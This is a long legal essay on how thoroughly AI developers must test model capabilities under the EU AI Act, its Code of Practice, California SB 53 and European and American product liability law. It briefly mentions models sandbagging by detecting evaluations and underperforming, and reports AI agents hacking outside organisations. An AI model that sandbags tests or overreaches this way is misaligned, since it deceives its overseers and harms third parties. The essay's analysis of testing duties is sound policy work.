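# "State of the art" and "best efforts" as legal standards for AI capability testing

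## What AI laws say about how thoroughly a model must be tested

"State of the art" and "best efforts" are legal terms that set how well someone must perform a task, or how hard they must try, without listing the steps. Courts and regulators have long applied them, and related terms such as "reasonable care", in disputes over defective products, data breaches, workplace safety and commercial contracts. Lawmakers have begun to write similar words into AI laws. The European Union requires the companies behind the most capable AI models to evaluate them for large-scale dangers, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. California requires such companies to publish how they do this. Neither law specifies how hard the testers must try. Courts have decided almost no cases on AI testing, so a developer that wants to know when it has done enough has to look at what the same words mean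 in other areas of law.

### Elicitation, and why a weak test can mislead

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and counts the successes. The count depends on the model and on how the testers word the instructions (the prompt), which software tools they let the model use, how many attempts and how much computing time they allow, and whether they first train the model further on similar work. Elicitation is the specialists' term for this kind of technical work, which aims to bring out the full range of what a model can do. Under-elicitation is testing that makes a model look less capable than it is.

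Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that involve breaking into a computer system, and has decided to add strict safeguards to any model that can complete more than half of them. Its new model has a 15% chance of success on each attempt. Testers who allow one attempt per task will record about 15 completed tasks, far below the threshold. If they allow ten attempts per task, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, so they will record about 80 completed tasks. If a debugging program raises the model's chance per attempt to 30%, five attempts are enough to complete about 83. The model's underlying abilities are the same in all three tests. An attacker who can see when a break-in has worked loses little by trying again, so the higher figures are a better guide to the danger.

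Capability tests mostly err by underestimating what a model can do. A model is unlikely to complete dozens of difficult tasks by luck, so a high score is good evidence that it has the ability. A low score can mean either that the model cannot do the work or that the test failed to bring the ability out. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests may score near zero until someone removes the refusals, and a bug in the test software can have the same effect. Some models may also detect an evaluation and underperform in it, which is known as sandbagging.

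Better elicitation takes computing power, staff and weeks of work before a release, and it has no natural end because there is nearly always another prompt or tool to try. Developers also have a commercial reason to stop early, since a low score spares them the safeguards a high score would trigger. It therefore matters how much testing the law requires.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

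The central European provision is *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which binds providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are roughly the most advanced models, whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Paragraph 1(a) requires providers to evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", which means deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, with the aim of "identifying and mitigating systemic risks".

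Grammatically, "state of the art" describes the protocols and tools, and the article does not mention elicitation. This leaves room for a provider to take an excellent set of tests and run it once with a poor prompt. "Standardised" is also in tension with "state of the art", because a protocol becomes standard after many people have adopted it, and by then researchers may well have something better.

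The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary document that providers can sign. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and colleagues led the working groups behind its Safety and Security chapter. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept among themselves as best for assessing and mitigating systemic risks at a given time. "State of the art" is a higher standard, defined as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". The Code ranks "more innovative" methods above the state of the art. "Appropriate", a word used throughout the chapter, does not correspond to a fixed level. A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating the risk, and depending on the case, a best practice may suffice or the provider may have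 to go further.

These definitions differ in whose work sets the standard as well as in how demanding they are. Best practice depends on what a handful of competing companies accept. The forefront of research presumably includes universities, government institutes and independent evaluators, so a provider that tests exactly as its rivals do could meet the best-practice definition but fall short of the forefront. The glossary leaves open whether the forefront also includes a technique that one company has developed and kept secret.

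Elicitation falls under the higher term. Appendix 3.2 of the Code commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The examples are the ones a practitioner would expect: more computing time per answer, better tools and surrounding software (known as scaffolding), prompt engineering and further training. Taken literally, a duty to "minimise" under-elicitation would never let the testers stop. Two minimum requirements give it a more definite floor:

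- Signatories must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers who figure in the relevant risk scenario. If the scenario is a criminal group with good programmers, the testers have to get as much out of the model as that group could.
- They must also match the context in which they expect people to use the model, including equivalent tools and scaffolding. This takes in products the provider is planning or considering. It also takes in known uses of similar models, where the provider cannot exclude a similar use of its own.

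The minimum level of elicitation needed to match misusers depends on which misusers the provider considers. Signatories write their own risk scenarios, which must be appropriate, and a scenario about a lone amateur calls for much less elicitation than one about a well-funded team. Appendix 3.2 gives no figures for the misusers' numbers, time or budget, although the Code does give such figures for outside attackers in its separate rules on protecting models from theft. It defines those attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals who work for several months with up to one million euros.

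Some provisions on resources are more specific. Evaluation teams must have adequate staff, a computing budget large enough for long and repeated runs, and engineering support to find the bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". They must also have enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example for most risks and methods. Under Measure 4.1, signatories then add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties, so the drafters evidently expected even good testing to miss something.

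### What limits the European duty

Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment that a signatory carries out before placing a model on the market and again after certain changes. Signatories also run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at set points during development, but Measure 1.2 exempts these from the appendix.

The Code's recitals, the introductory statements that guide its interpretation, add two broader limits. First, the degree of scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, "in particular" in the level of detail of documents and reports. That phrase suggests that the drafters had paperwork in mind at least as much as testing effort, though the principle covers both. Second, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a provider can conclusively rule out the systemic risk with a less advanced method.

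The word "conclusively" makes the exception narrow. Under-elicitation produces low scores on simple tests, so a low score will seldom rule anything out by itself. The exception makes most sense where a model falls far short of the capability in question. For example, a model that cannot write a working program even after further training hardly needs an elaborate study of its hacking ability. The recital is also in some tension with the appendix, which calls for state-of-the-art elicitation without an "often" or an "unless". A provider that relied on the exception would have to argue that the recital softens the appendix's more specific text. Two other recitals would weigh against that argument. One favours precaution where scientific data are incomplete, and the other favours reading the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

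The phrase "best efforts" occurs only once in the chapter, in Measure 3.5, on monitoring after release. Signatories promise best efforts to gather information that helps them estimate when their future models will reach higher levels of risk. This is a secondary duty about forecasting, and it should not be read as the standard for elicitation. The phrase is used mainly in contract law, where judges have had to decide how hard a party that has promised best efforts must try. Their decisions can inform a dispute over elicitation only by analogy.

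### Legal force and enforcement in the EU

Under Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act, a signatory may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard, a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, is published. Adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", whereas compliance with a harmonised standard would give a provider a presumption of conformity for whatever the standard covers. Providers that follow neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A company could therefore follow all of Appendix 3.2 and still, in principle, breach Article 55, while one that never signed the Code may comply fully.

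Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, when the European Commission's AI Office began enforcement against providers of general-purpose models, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). WSGR's law firm alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers to request information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes 500 million euros, as it does for the largest developers. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission will examine models itself, with the help of any independent experts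 it appoints. The Commission could therefore run its own tests and compare its results with the provider's.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, according to the lawyer Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under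 human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. Virkkunen named security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use as subjects of the requests, and of these external evaluation is the closest to elicitation.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had sent the two companies further questions about the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urge the EU to go beyond requesting information and carry out evaluations, followed if necessary by fines and removal from the market. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend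 on what providers declare about themselves.

The investigation has exposed doubt about whether the Act covers testing before a model is placed on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption excludes it. The definition of a general-purpose model does leave out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", but Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". Even if the lawyers are right, a provider would arguably have to evaluate a model once it was on the market, and the quality of its earlier tests would matter then. It is less clear how the Act applies to a model that a company keeps for its own use.

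### California, New York and the federal question

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, but it does not prescribe a level of testing. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage.

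The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, several of which concern testing directly. The developer must explain how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews those assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it uses third parties to assess the risk. It must also explain how it applies mitigations, secures unreleased models against theft, responds to safety incidents, handles the risks of internal use, governs the process internally and keeps the framework up to date. The remaining matter, which the statute lists first, is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

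SB 53 comes closest to setting a quality standard when it requires the developer to describe its approach to incorporating best practices, but it neither defines those practices nor separately requires the developer to meet them. The word "elicit" appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, where it refers to evaluations designed to provoke deceptive behaviour, but no provision sets a level of elicitation. The legislature's opening findings say that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but this finding does not impose a duty. The law's force comes from the obligation to comply with the published framework, backed by a ban on false statements and by civil penalties. Best practices are the lower standard in the European Code, and California requires only that the developer explain how it intends to meet them.

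New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, also relies on published frameworks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and its duties are due to start on 1 January 2027. Federal law could pre-empt, or displace, both statutes. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and called for a federal statute to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so the two acts bind developers unless Congress overrides them or a court sets them aside.

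### Some legal concepts, and the question that divides the views

These duties can be compared with older ones based on strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, a person must pay for a certain kind of harm however careful they were. In its pure form, a developer would owe the same after a perfect test as after none. Legislators often add defences, though, and some of these depend on the quality of testing. Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same position, so the quality of testing matters even when no defence is raised.

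An obligation of conduct is a duty to act with the required care. A surgeon, for example, agrees to operate competently but does not guarantee a cure. An obligation of result is breached whenever the promised outcome is not achieved. Article 55(1)(a) reads like an obligation of conduct. A provider that evaluates its model to the required level but misses a dangerous capability has arguably complied, while one that tests carelessly is in breach even if the model turns out to be harmless.

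Lawyers also distinguish a rule, which fixes in advance what someone must do, from a standard, which leaves that to be decided when a case comes up. "Allow ten attempts at every task" would be a rule, while "state of the art" is a standard. SB 53 uses rules to define whom it covers, with figures for computing power and revenue, but describes the substance of the assessment in open-ended language. The Code gives 20 business days only as an example, not as a rule.

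To apply a standard, someone has to choose what a court or regulator should compare the developer's testing with. The developer in the earlier example allowed one attempt per task, recorded 15 successes and released its model. A university group may have published a method some months earlier that would have produced 80 successes. The other leading developers may also have allowed only one attempt. The developer's own framework may have promised five attempts, and the extra runs may have cost very little compared with the harm they could have averted. The testing was adequate by some of these comparisons and plainly inadequate by others, and each comparison has a basis in an established area of law.

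## The view that testing must match the best accessible science: European product liability

European product liability law judges a producer against the best scientific knowledge it could have obtained, regardless of what its competitors do. By that standard, the developer that allowed one attempt per task and recorded 15 successes should have used the university group's published method, even though the other leading developers also allowed only one attempt. This view rests on the development risks defence, in which a producer whose product has injured someone argues that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. The product liability lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) say it is also known as the "state-of-the-art" defence. Courts have been interpreting the defence's actual wording, "the state of scientific and technical knowledge", since the 1990s, and it is close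 to the phrase in Article 55 of the EU AI Act.

### How the defence works

The European Community adopted its first product liability directive in 1985, after discussions that began around 1970 in response to the thalidomide scandal. The directive makes producers strictly liable, so an injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but need not prove that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

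The defence matters only once the injured person has proved all this. Under Article 7(e), the producer escapes liability if it proves that, when it put the product into circulation, science and technology were not advanced enough for anyone to find the defect. A producer that could have found the defect but had no way to repair it has no defence. Under the 1985 text, knowledge that emerges later does not count.

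Suppose a criminal uses the developer's model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient dies when equipment fails. A court would first have to find the model defective, perhaps because the public was entitled to expect safeguards against that kind of use. The developer might reply that its tests had shown little hacking ability, but it would have to prove that no method then known to science could have revealed the ability. If the university group had already published its method, the defence would very probably fail.

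None of this creates a duty to test. A developer with poor tests is not liable under this law until its product injures someone. The defence is useful here because courts applying it have had to decide whose knowledge counts.

### The most advanced knowledge, if it was accessible

The leading decision is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had implemented the directive in its own words, through the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which allows the defence where "a producer of products of the same description" could not have been expected to discover the defect. The European Commission objected that this turned strict liability into negligence, since a producer could avoid liability by showing that it had taken the usual precautions in its industry.

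The Court dismissed the Commission's case because the Commission had not cited any British judgment that read the Act in this way, and the Act itself required judges to interpret it in line with the directive. But the Court agreed with much of the Commission's argument about what the defence means. Producers are judged against scientific and technical knowledge, "including the most advanced level of such knowledge", and not against the practices and safety standards of their industry. The test is objective, so a producer is presumed to have that knowledge regardless of what it actually knew or could have found out. However, the knowledge must have been accessible when the producer put the product into circulation. The Court acknowledged that this condition "raises difficulties of interpretation" and left national courts to resolve them.

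Under the ruling, a developer cannot defend itself by pointing to common practice. If every leading laboratory runs one attempt per task, that shows only what the industry does. Research by universities, government institutes and independent evaluators also counts, as does relevant work in other fields, such as software security. The Court made no allowance for cost, so a method that needs a lot of computing time is as much a part of scientific knowledge as a better prompt. Because testers can always keep trying to elicit an ability, a developer might struggle to prove that no known method, run for longer, would have exposed it.

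The best-known illustration of accessibility comes from Advocate General Giuseppe Tesauro, who advised the Court on the case. Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence* recounts his example, in which an American university publishes research in an international English-language journal and an academic in Manchuria publishes similar work in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. A European producer should know about the American study but could be excused for missing the Manchurian one. Howells (1999), in *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*, describes the underlying test as reasonableness, based on the actual opportunities for the information to circulate.

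The example is now dated because, as Hogan Lovells point out, anyone can find a Chinese journal and machine-translate it within seconds. A producer can therefore no longer realistically plead that published work was inaccessible. They think the harder problem is picking out the valid findings. A search for papers on measles and encephalitis would have produced a few hundred results in 2000 and many tens of thousands by the time they wrote, many of them without rigorous peer review. Elicitation research has the same problem, because much of it appears in preprints, blog posts and code repositories. A developer could hardly call this material inaccessible, but it could argue more convincingly that nobody could have told in time which of a hundred proposed techniques worked.

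In Howells's account, a risk is first unknown, then discovered, published as a minority opinion, accepted by most experts and finally generally recognised. Howells thinks a negligence claim would succeed only at the last stage, but under the directive a producer loses the defence once someone has published the discovery, even if most experts still reject it. So if a small group publishes a prompting technique that most specialists doubt, and the technique turns out to work, the publication counts against a developer that ignored it. Howells applied the same reasoning to the millennium bug, a software flaw that the technical literature had discussed by 1990. A producer could not rely on the fact that whole sectors of industry had not heard of it.

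### Infected blood, faulty airbags and known risks

The European Court also did not settle what exactly must have been undiscoverable. A producer may know that some of its products are dangerous without being able to tell which ones. National courts have disagreed about whether the defence covers that situation.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions or blood products sued the bodies that supplied blood in England and Wales. The virus came from the donors themselves, according to the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II*. Mr Justice Burton held that the blood was defective and that the defence failed. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that the producers' inability to detect the virus in an individual bag was irrelevant, because they knew that it might be there. Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment* states more generally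 that once a producer knows or ought to know of a risk, it supplies the product at its own risk. Burton also thought that the tests the producer could or should have used should not be considered in deciding whether the blood was defective.

The District Court of Amsterdam had reached the opposite result two years earlier, in *Scholten v Sanquin*. The case summary *Rb. Amsterdam 3 February 1999, NJ 1999, 621 (HIV-contaminated blood)*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), describes a patient who received HIV-infected blood during heart surgery. The donor had probably caught the virus so recently that no test could yet detect it. The court agreed with the patient about the safety that people may expect of donated blood, given its vital importance. But it accepted the defence because nobody could have found the virus in that donation, even though everyone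 knew that blood could carry HIV.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a position close to Burton's in a 2009 ruling on airbags, which the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) reprints in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). In April 2003, both side airbags on the driver's side of a BMW misfired. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the verge, and that the airbags had injured his carotid artery and caused a stroke. The lower court rejected his claim. It found that BMW had learned of the danger in this car only in August 2000, months after the car went on the road, when the company received a research report on 692 accidents with suspected airbag faults.

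The Federal Court set that judgment aside. The lower court should have examined whether knowledge about such misfires was objectively available when the car went on sale, and the date one report reached BMW did not settle that. More importantly, the defence applies only if the general risk of the chosen design was undiscoverable, even if the specific fault was. BMW knew of that general risk, since it had recalled the previous model in 1999 because its side airbags could misfire. It then changed the control software, changed it again for the new car, and believed it had solved the problem. The Court held that such a mistaken belief does not give a producer the defence. It sent the case back for further findings without awarding the driver anything.

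In the same judgment, the Court set a more lenient standard for how safe a design must be. A producer must use the latest science and technology, which may be ahead of industry practice. But it need not adopt a safer design until that design is ready for series production, which excludes designs still on the drawing board or in trials. The Court also took cost into account, and demanded more where the danger to life and health is greater. If a risk is unavoidable, the producer must weigh it against the product's benefits and consider whether to sell the product at all.

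In a later case about a water heater (reproduced in Omnilex, 2013), the Federal Court held that outside approval does not give a producer the defence either. The model carried a German mark for tested safety, and an independent inspector had checked the unit itself and found no defect. By the same logic, a developer could not establish the defence merely with a favourable report from an external evaluator.

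### Whether under-elicitation defeats the defence from the start

These rulings are a problem for AI developers because under-elicitation is a known risk, and the EU Code's safety margin exists partly to allow for it. Burton's reasoning would suggest that a developer releases its model at its own risk. The airbag ruling fits even better, since a model, like a car, is a single design, and the hospital case would concern a flaw in that design. A developer may discover that its last model was better at hacking than the tests had shown, improve its tests, and believe the reassuring results for the next model. If those results are wrong, the developer is in much the same position as BMW.

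The best reply is that this describes the risk too broadly. Every manufacturer of a complicated product knows that its tests may have missed something. If that awareness defeated the defence, none of them could use it, yet the EU legislature kept the defence when it rewrote the directive in 2024 and extended the law to software. The courts that rejected the defence were considering narrower risks. The blood suppliers knew of a particular infection, and BMW knew that the side airbags in the previous model could misfire. A developer whose earlier models could not hack, even under the best elicitation available, has no comparable warning.

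Whether the defence succeeds probably depends on the type of ability. The Code names large-scale cyberattacks and help with biological weapons as risks that signatories must assess, so a developer can hardly claim that these possibilities were unknown. Courts that follow the English or German approach would probably reject the defence for such abilities, however well the developer had tested, but would accept it for a danger that nobody had thought of. A court that followed the Amsterdam decision could still accept the defence for a model's hacking ability if the developer proved that no accessible method would have revealed it.

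This limits what a developer can learn from product liability law about how thoroughly to test. If a known risk is enough to defeat the defence, the developer owes the same compensation after the best possible test as after a poor one. It still has a financial reason to test well, since testing may reveal the danger in time to prevent the injury, but the law sets no level of testing that is enough. The comparison with the best accessible science matters in practice only where the defence remains available, either because the danger was new or because the court accepts that a known danger may be undiscoverable in a given product.

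A developer might also borrow the German rule about designs and argue that an elicitation method counts only when it is ready for routine use. This would be reasonable as a matter of fairness, because researchers sometimes demonstrate a technique on a small model and engineers may then need months to make it work on a large one. But the argument does not fit the case law well. The Federal Court applied the readiness condition to measures that make a product safer. For knowledge of dangers, it required only that the knowledge be objectively accessible, and a test is a way of gaining knowledge. The developer would do better to argue that scientists did not yet know how to find the defect until someone had adapted the technique to large models.

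### Methods kept secret inside one laboratory

Suppose a leading AI company developed the method that produces 80 successes and has kept it secret. The European Court's judgment does not settle whether such a method is accessible, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

If a rival causes the injury, the stronger argument is that the method was not accessible to that rival. Tesauro would have excused a producer for missing research in a Chinese journal that anyone in the region could read, and a trade secret has even less opportunity to circulate. Howells doubts that telling colleagues about a discovery is enough to disseminate it. Presenting it at a conference may not be enough either if the proceedings stay private.

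The Court introduced the accessibility condition so that a producer would not be liable for failing to use knowledge it had no means of getting. Holding the rival liable would defeat that purpose, but there is a serious argument for doing so, based on the words "most advanced level". The secret method proves that science could have found the defect, and the directive is meant to compensate victims, who had no more access to the method than the rival did. If secret methods don't count against other companies, companies that each hide their best techniques will also hold down the level of knowledge that courts can apply to their competitors. The argument is particularly serious in an industry where a few companies do much of the advanced work.

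The position is less clear if the laboratory that invented the method releases a model without using it. The laboratory can argue that the test is objective, so a producer's actual knowledge is irrelevant. It can add that a method known only to its own staff has not entered scientific knowledge, and so is not legally accessible to anyone. It can also argue that a contrary rule would discourage testing research, because a company that invests in such research would have a weaker defence than one that does none.

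But the accessibility condition protects producers from knowledge that was out of their reach, and the laboratory could have obtained this knowledge from its own employees. One can read the objective test as a minimum that stops a producer from pleading ignorance but doesn't allow it to disregard what it knows. The airbag ruling gives this reading some support, because the Federal Court relied on BMW's own knowledge of the earlier misfires when it rejected the defence, although BMW had acted on that knowledge in a recall and had not kept it secret. This still seems the better view, because it would be odd to let a company prove that a defect was undiscoverable when its own staff knew how to discover it. Even if a court disagreed, the victim could bring an ordinary negligence claim, where a decision not to use the company's best test would be damaging evidence.

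Methods that a few organisations share fall between these cases. A company might describe a technique to a government institute under a confidentiality agreement, or to several competitors at a closed workshop. A court that followed Tesauro would consider who had a real opportunity to learn of the technique, so it could be accessible to the workshop's participants but not to a start-up that wasn't there.

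Product liability suggests a workable reading of the Code's "state of the art", in which a company must use its own secret techniques but not those of its rivals. This is only an analogy, because the defence determines who bears the cost of an injury, whereas a regulator applying Article 55 decides whether to fine a company that may have injured nobody. That difference could justify a less demanding standard under the Code.

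### What changes on 9 December 2026

The old directive covered "movables", which left it unclear whether software counted. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly defines software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reported that one of its recitals treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. They exempt free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business may well be covered.

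Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data not used for professional purposes. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover money that an AI agent loses for its user. Many of the harms that capability tests are meant to prevent would involve death or injury, so the directive could cover them. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model also caused the damage.

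The defence is now in Article 11(1)(e). The maker of the finished product can use it, and so can other businesses liable under the directive, such as importers and component manufacturers. The directive now refers to the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", which puts part of the 1997 judgment into the legislation. The defence's wording does not mention accessibility, so the argument about secret methods remains open.

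The larger change is that knowledge from after the release date is now relevant too, because the article adds "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates or upgrades. A company that runs a model on its own servers can update it at any time, so its control lasts as long as the service does. The position is less certain for a model that users have downloaded, because the developer can publish a new version but cannot make anyone install it.

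Suppose a developer releases a model in January, researchers publish a much better elicitation method in June, and the model contributes to an injury in September. The June publication would have been irrelevant under the 1985 directive, but under the new one it probably defeats the defence if the method would have exposed the relevant ability and the developer still controlled the model. The article joins the release date and the period of control with "or", so a manufacturer might claim that it can choose between them, but that reading would make adding the period of control pointless. It is also unclear whether a discovery made after the injury would count. In practice, a developer that wants to keep the defence has to follow the research after release and retest its models when a better method appears.

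Manufacturers can also normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after release. This defence is unavailable if the defect was caused by software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, and that cause was within the manufacturer's control. The directive also gives injured people access to a defendant's evidence and, in some circumstances, presumes that a product was defective.

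Models released before 9 December 2026 stay under the old law, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after that date may bring an older product under the new rules. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or worsens an existing one. Further training that turned a weak hacking model into a strong one could meet that description.

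### National laws and opt-outs

The directive needs national legislation to take effect between private parties, and many governments are late. In the late summer of 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve countries had draft laws. Seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps without publishing a draft, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced a Bundestag vote for 8 October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) confirms that the law passed and applies from 9 December. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person cannot sue a company directly under the directive, but courts must interpret existing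 national law in line with it as far as they can.

Governments may also exclude the defence itself. They can keep existing exclusions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can introduce new ones later, but only for specific categories of product, and the exclusions must serve the public interest and be proportionate to their aim. A country could therefore try to abolish the defence for advanced AI models alone. Lanphear and colleagues found that most of the national drafts keep the defence. Hungary limits it for medicines and Germany excludes it for genetic engineering products, neither of which affects AI developers much. Finland excludes it altogether, so a developer whose defective model injures someone there will have to pay even if no scientist could have found the defect.

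## The view that a maker must know and test as an expert would: American product liability

American courts ask what an expert in the manufacturer's position would have known, including what the expert would have learned by testing. European law leaves testing to the producer, and courts ask afterwards whether science could have found the defect. American courts refer to a duty to test, though most will not let an injured person sue for inadequate testing alone. Product liability in the United States is mainly state law, so the rules vary by state.

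### Asbestos and the expert manufacturer

Clarence Borel fitted industrial insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until 1969, when asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, disabled him. He developed a related cancer and died before his case against the insulation makers came to trial. The jury set damages at about $79,000, and a federal appeals court applying Texas law upheld the verdict. Judge Wisdom (1973), in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, wrote that the law holds a manufacturer to "the knowledge and skill of an expert". The manufacturer must keep up with the science and test its product, with research "commensurate with the dangers involved". It may not simply rely on others to warn of those dangers.

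On this reasoning, a company whose model might help someone make a biological weapon has to test it more thoroughly than a company whose model recommends films. But the court did not decide how much testing would be "commensurate". It didn't need to, because none of the manufacturers had ever tested how its products affected the workers who used them.

The medical evidence in the case includes an example of a weak test. In 1945, researchers examined insulation workers in navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years or more to appear. In the 1960s, another team examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union and found asbestosis in almost half of them, and lung abnormalities in over 90% of those with more than forty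 years' experience. The 1945 researchers had cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced many more cases. An expert would have read their low figure with that caution in mind, and would be similarly cautious about an AI model's hacking score based on one attempt per task.

### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

Judge Wisdom limited the duty to warn to dangers a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp* (1982) removed that limit. In six consolidated lawsuits, asbestos companies argued that doctors had not recognised the danger to insulation workers until the 1960s. The court assumed this was true and still refused to allow a state-of-the-art defence. The products were unsafe without a warning, and the court thought the companies and their customers should bear the cost because the victims were innocent.

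Two of the court's other arguments apply to AI with some force. The first is that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, although the companies had treated it as outside their control. If ignorance is a defence, an industry that does little research gets more protection. The court also doubted that a trial could establish what was "knowable". Experts for each side would have to speculate about what scientists could have found in a given year with the tests then available, and perhaps about what they could have found if manufacturers had spent more on research earlier. A dispute over elicitation would raise the same questions, in a field where the companies under scrutiny do much of the research.

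The same court retreated from *Beshada* two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*. Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because she took a tetracycline antibiotic as a small child, between 1960 and 1963. The manufacturer said it had not known of this side effect. Justice Schreiber (1984) confined *Beshada* to its own circumstances without overruling it, and remarked that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". Under *Feldman*, a manufacturer is liable for failing to warn of dangers it knew about, or should have known about from information it could reasonably obtain.

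The rule is still demanding. Schreiber repeated that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge and may have to run tests of its own. In fields that affect public health, it may also have to seek out information about how people use its product. Complaints from a substantial number of doctors or consumers can be enough, so the information need not come from scientists. The manufacturer has to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because it is the party with the data. If it learns of the danger after the sale, it may have to warn existing customers.

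The drug company lost the verdict it had won at trial because it sold the drug without a warning for another year after writing to the federal drug regulator about tooth staining in November 1962. The regulator's reluctance to approve a warning for this drug did not excuse the delay. An AI developer that received credible reports of users getting far more out of its model than its own testers had would be in a similar position, and could hardly keep relying on the original score.

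*Feldman* only partly answers the argument about research spending. It requires an expert to investigate once there are grounds to suspect a danger. But if an entire industry has done too little research to raise any suspicion, *Feldman* protects the manufacturers from liability, while *Beshada* does not.

### California's rule: known or knowable

Most of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, although a court may apply another state's law if the injury happened there. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), Carl Anderson, an electrician, said that he had contracted lung disease from asbestos at a naval shipyard where he worked from 1941 to 1976. California's Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Panelli, joined most other states in holding that manufacturers could defend themselves with evidence that nobody could have known of the risk. The injured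 person has to show that the manufacturer did not adequately warn of a danger that scientists had found or could have found, judged by the "generally recognized and prevailing best" knowledge of the time.

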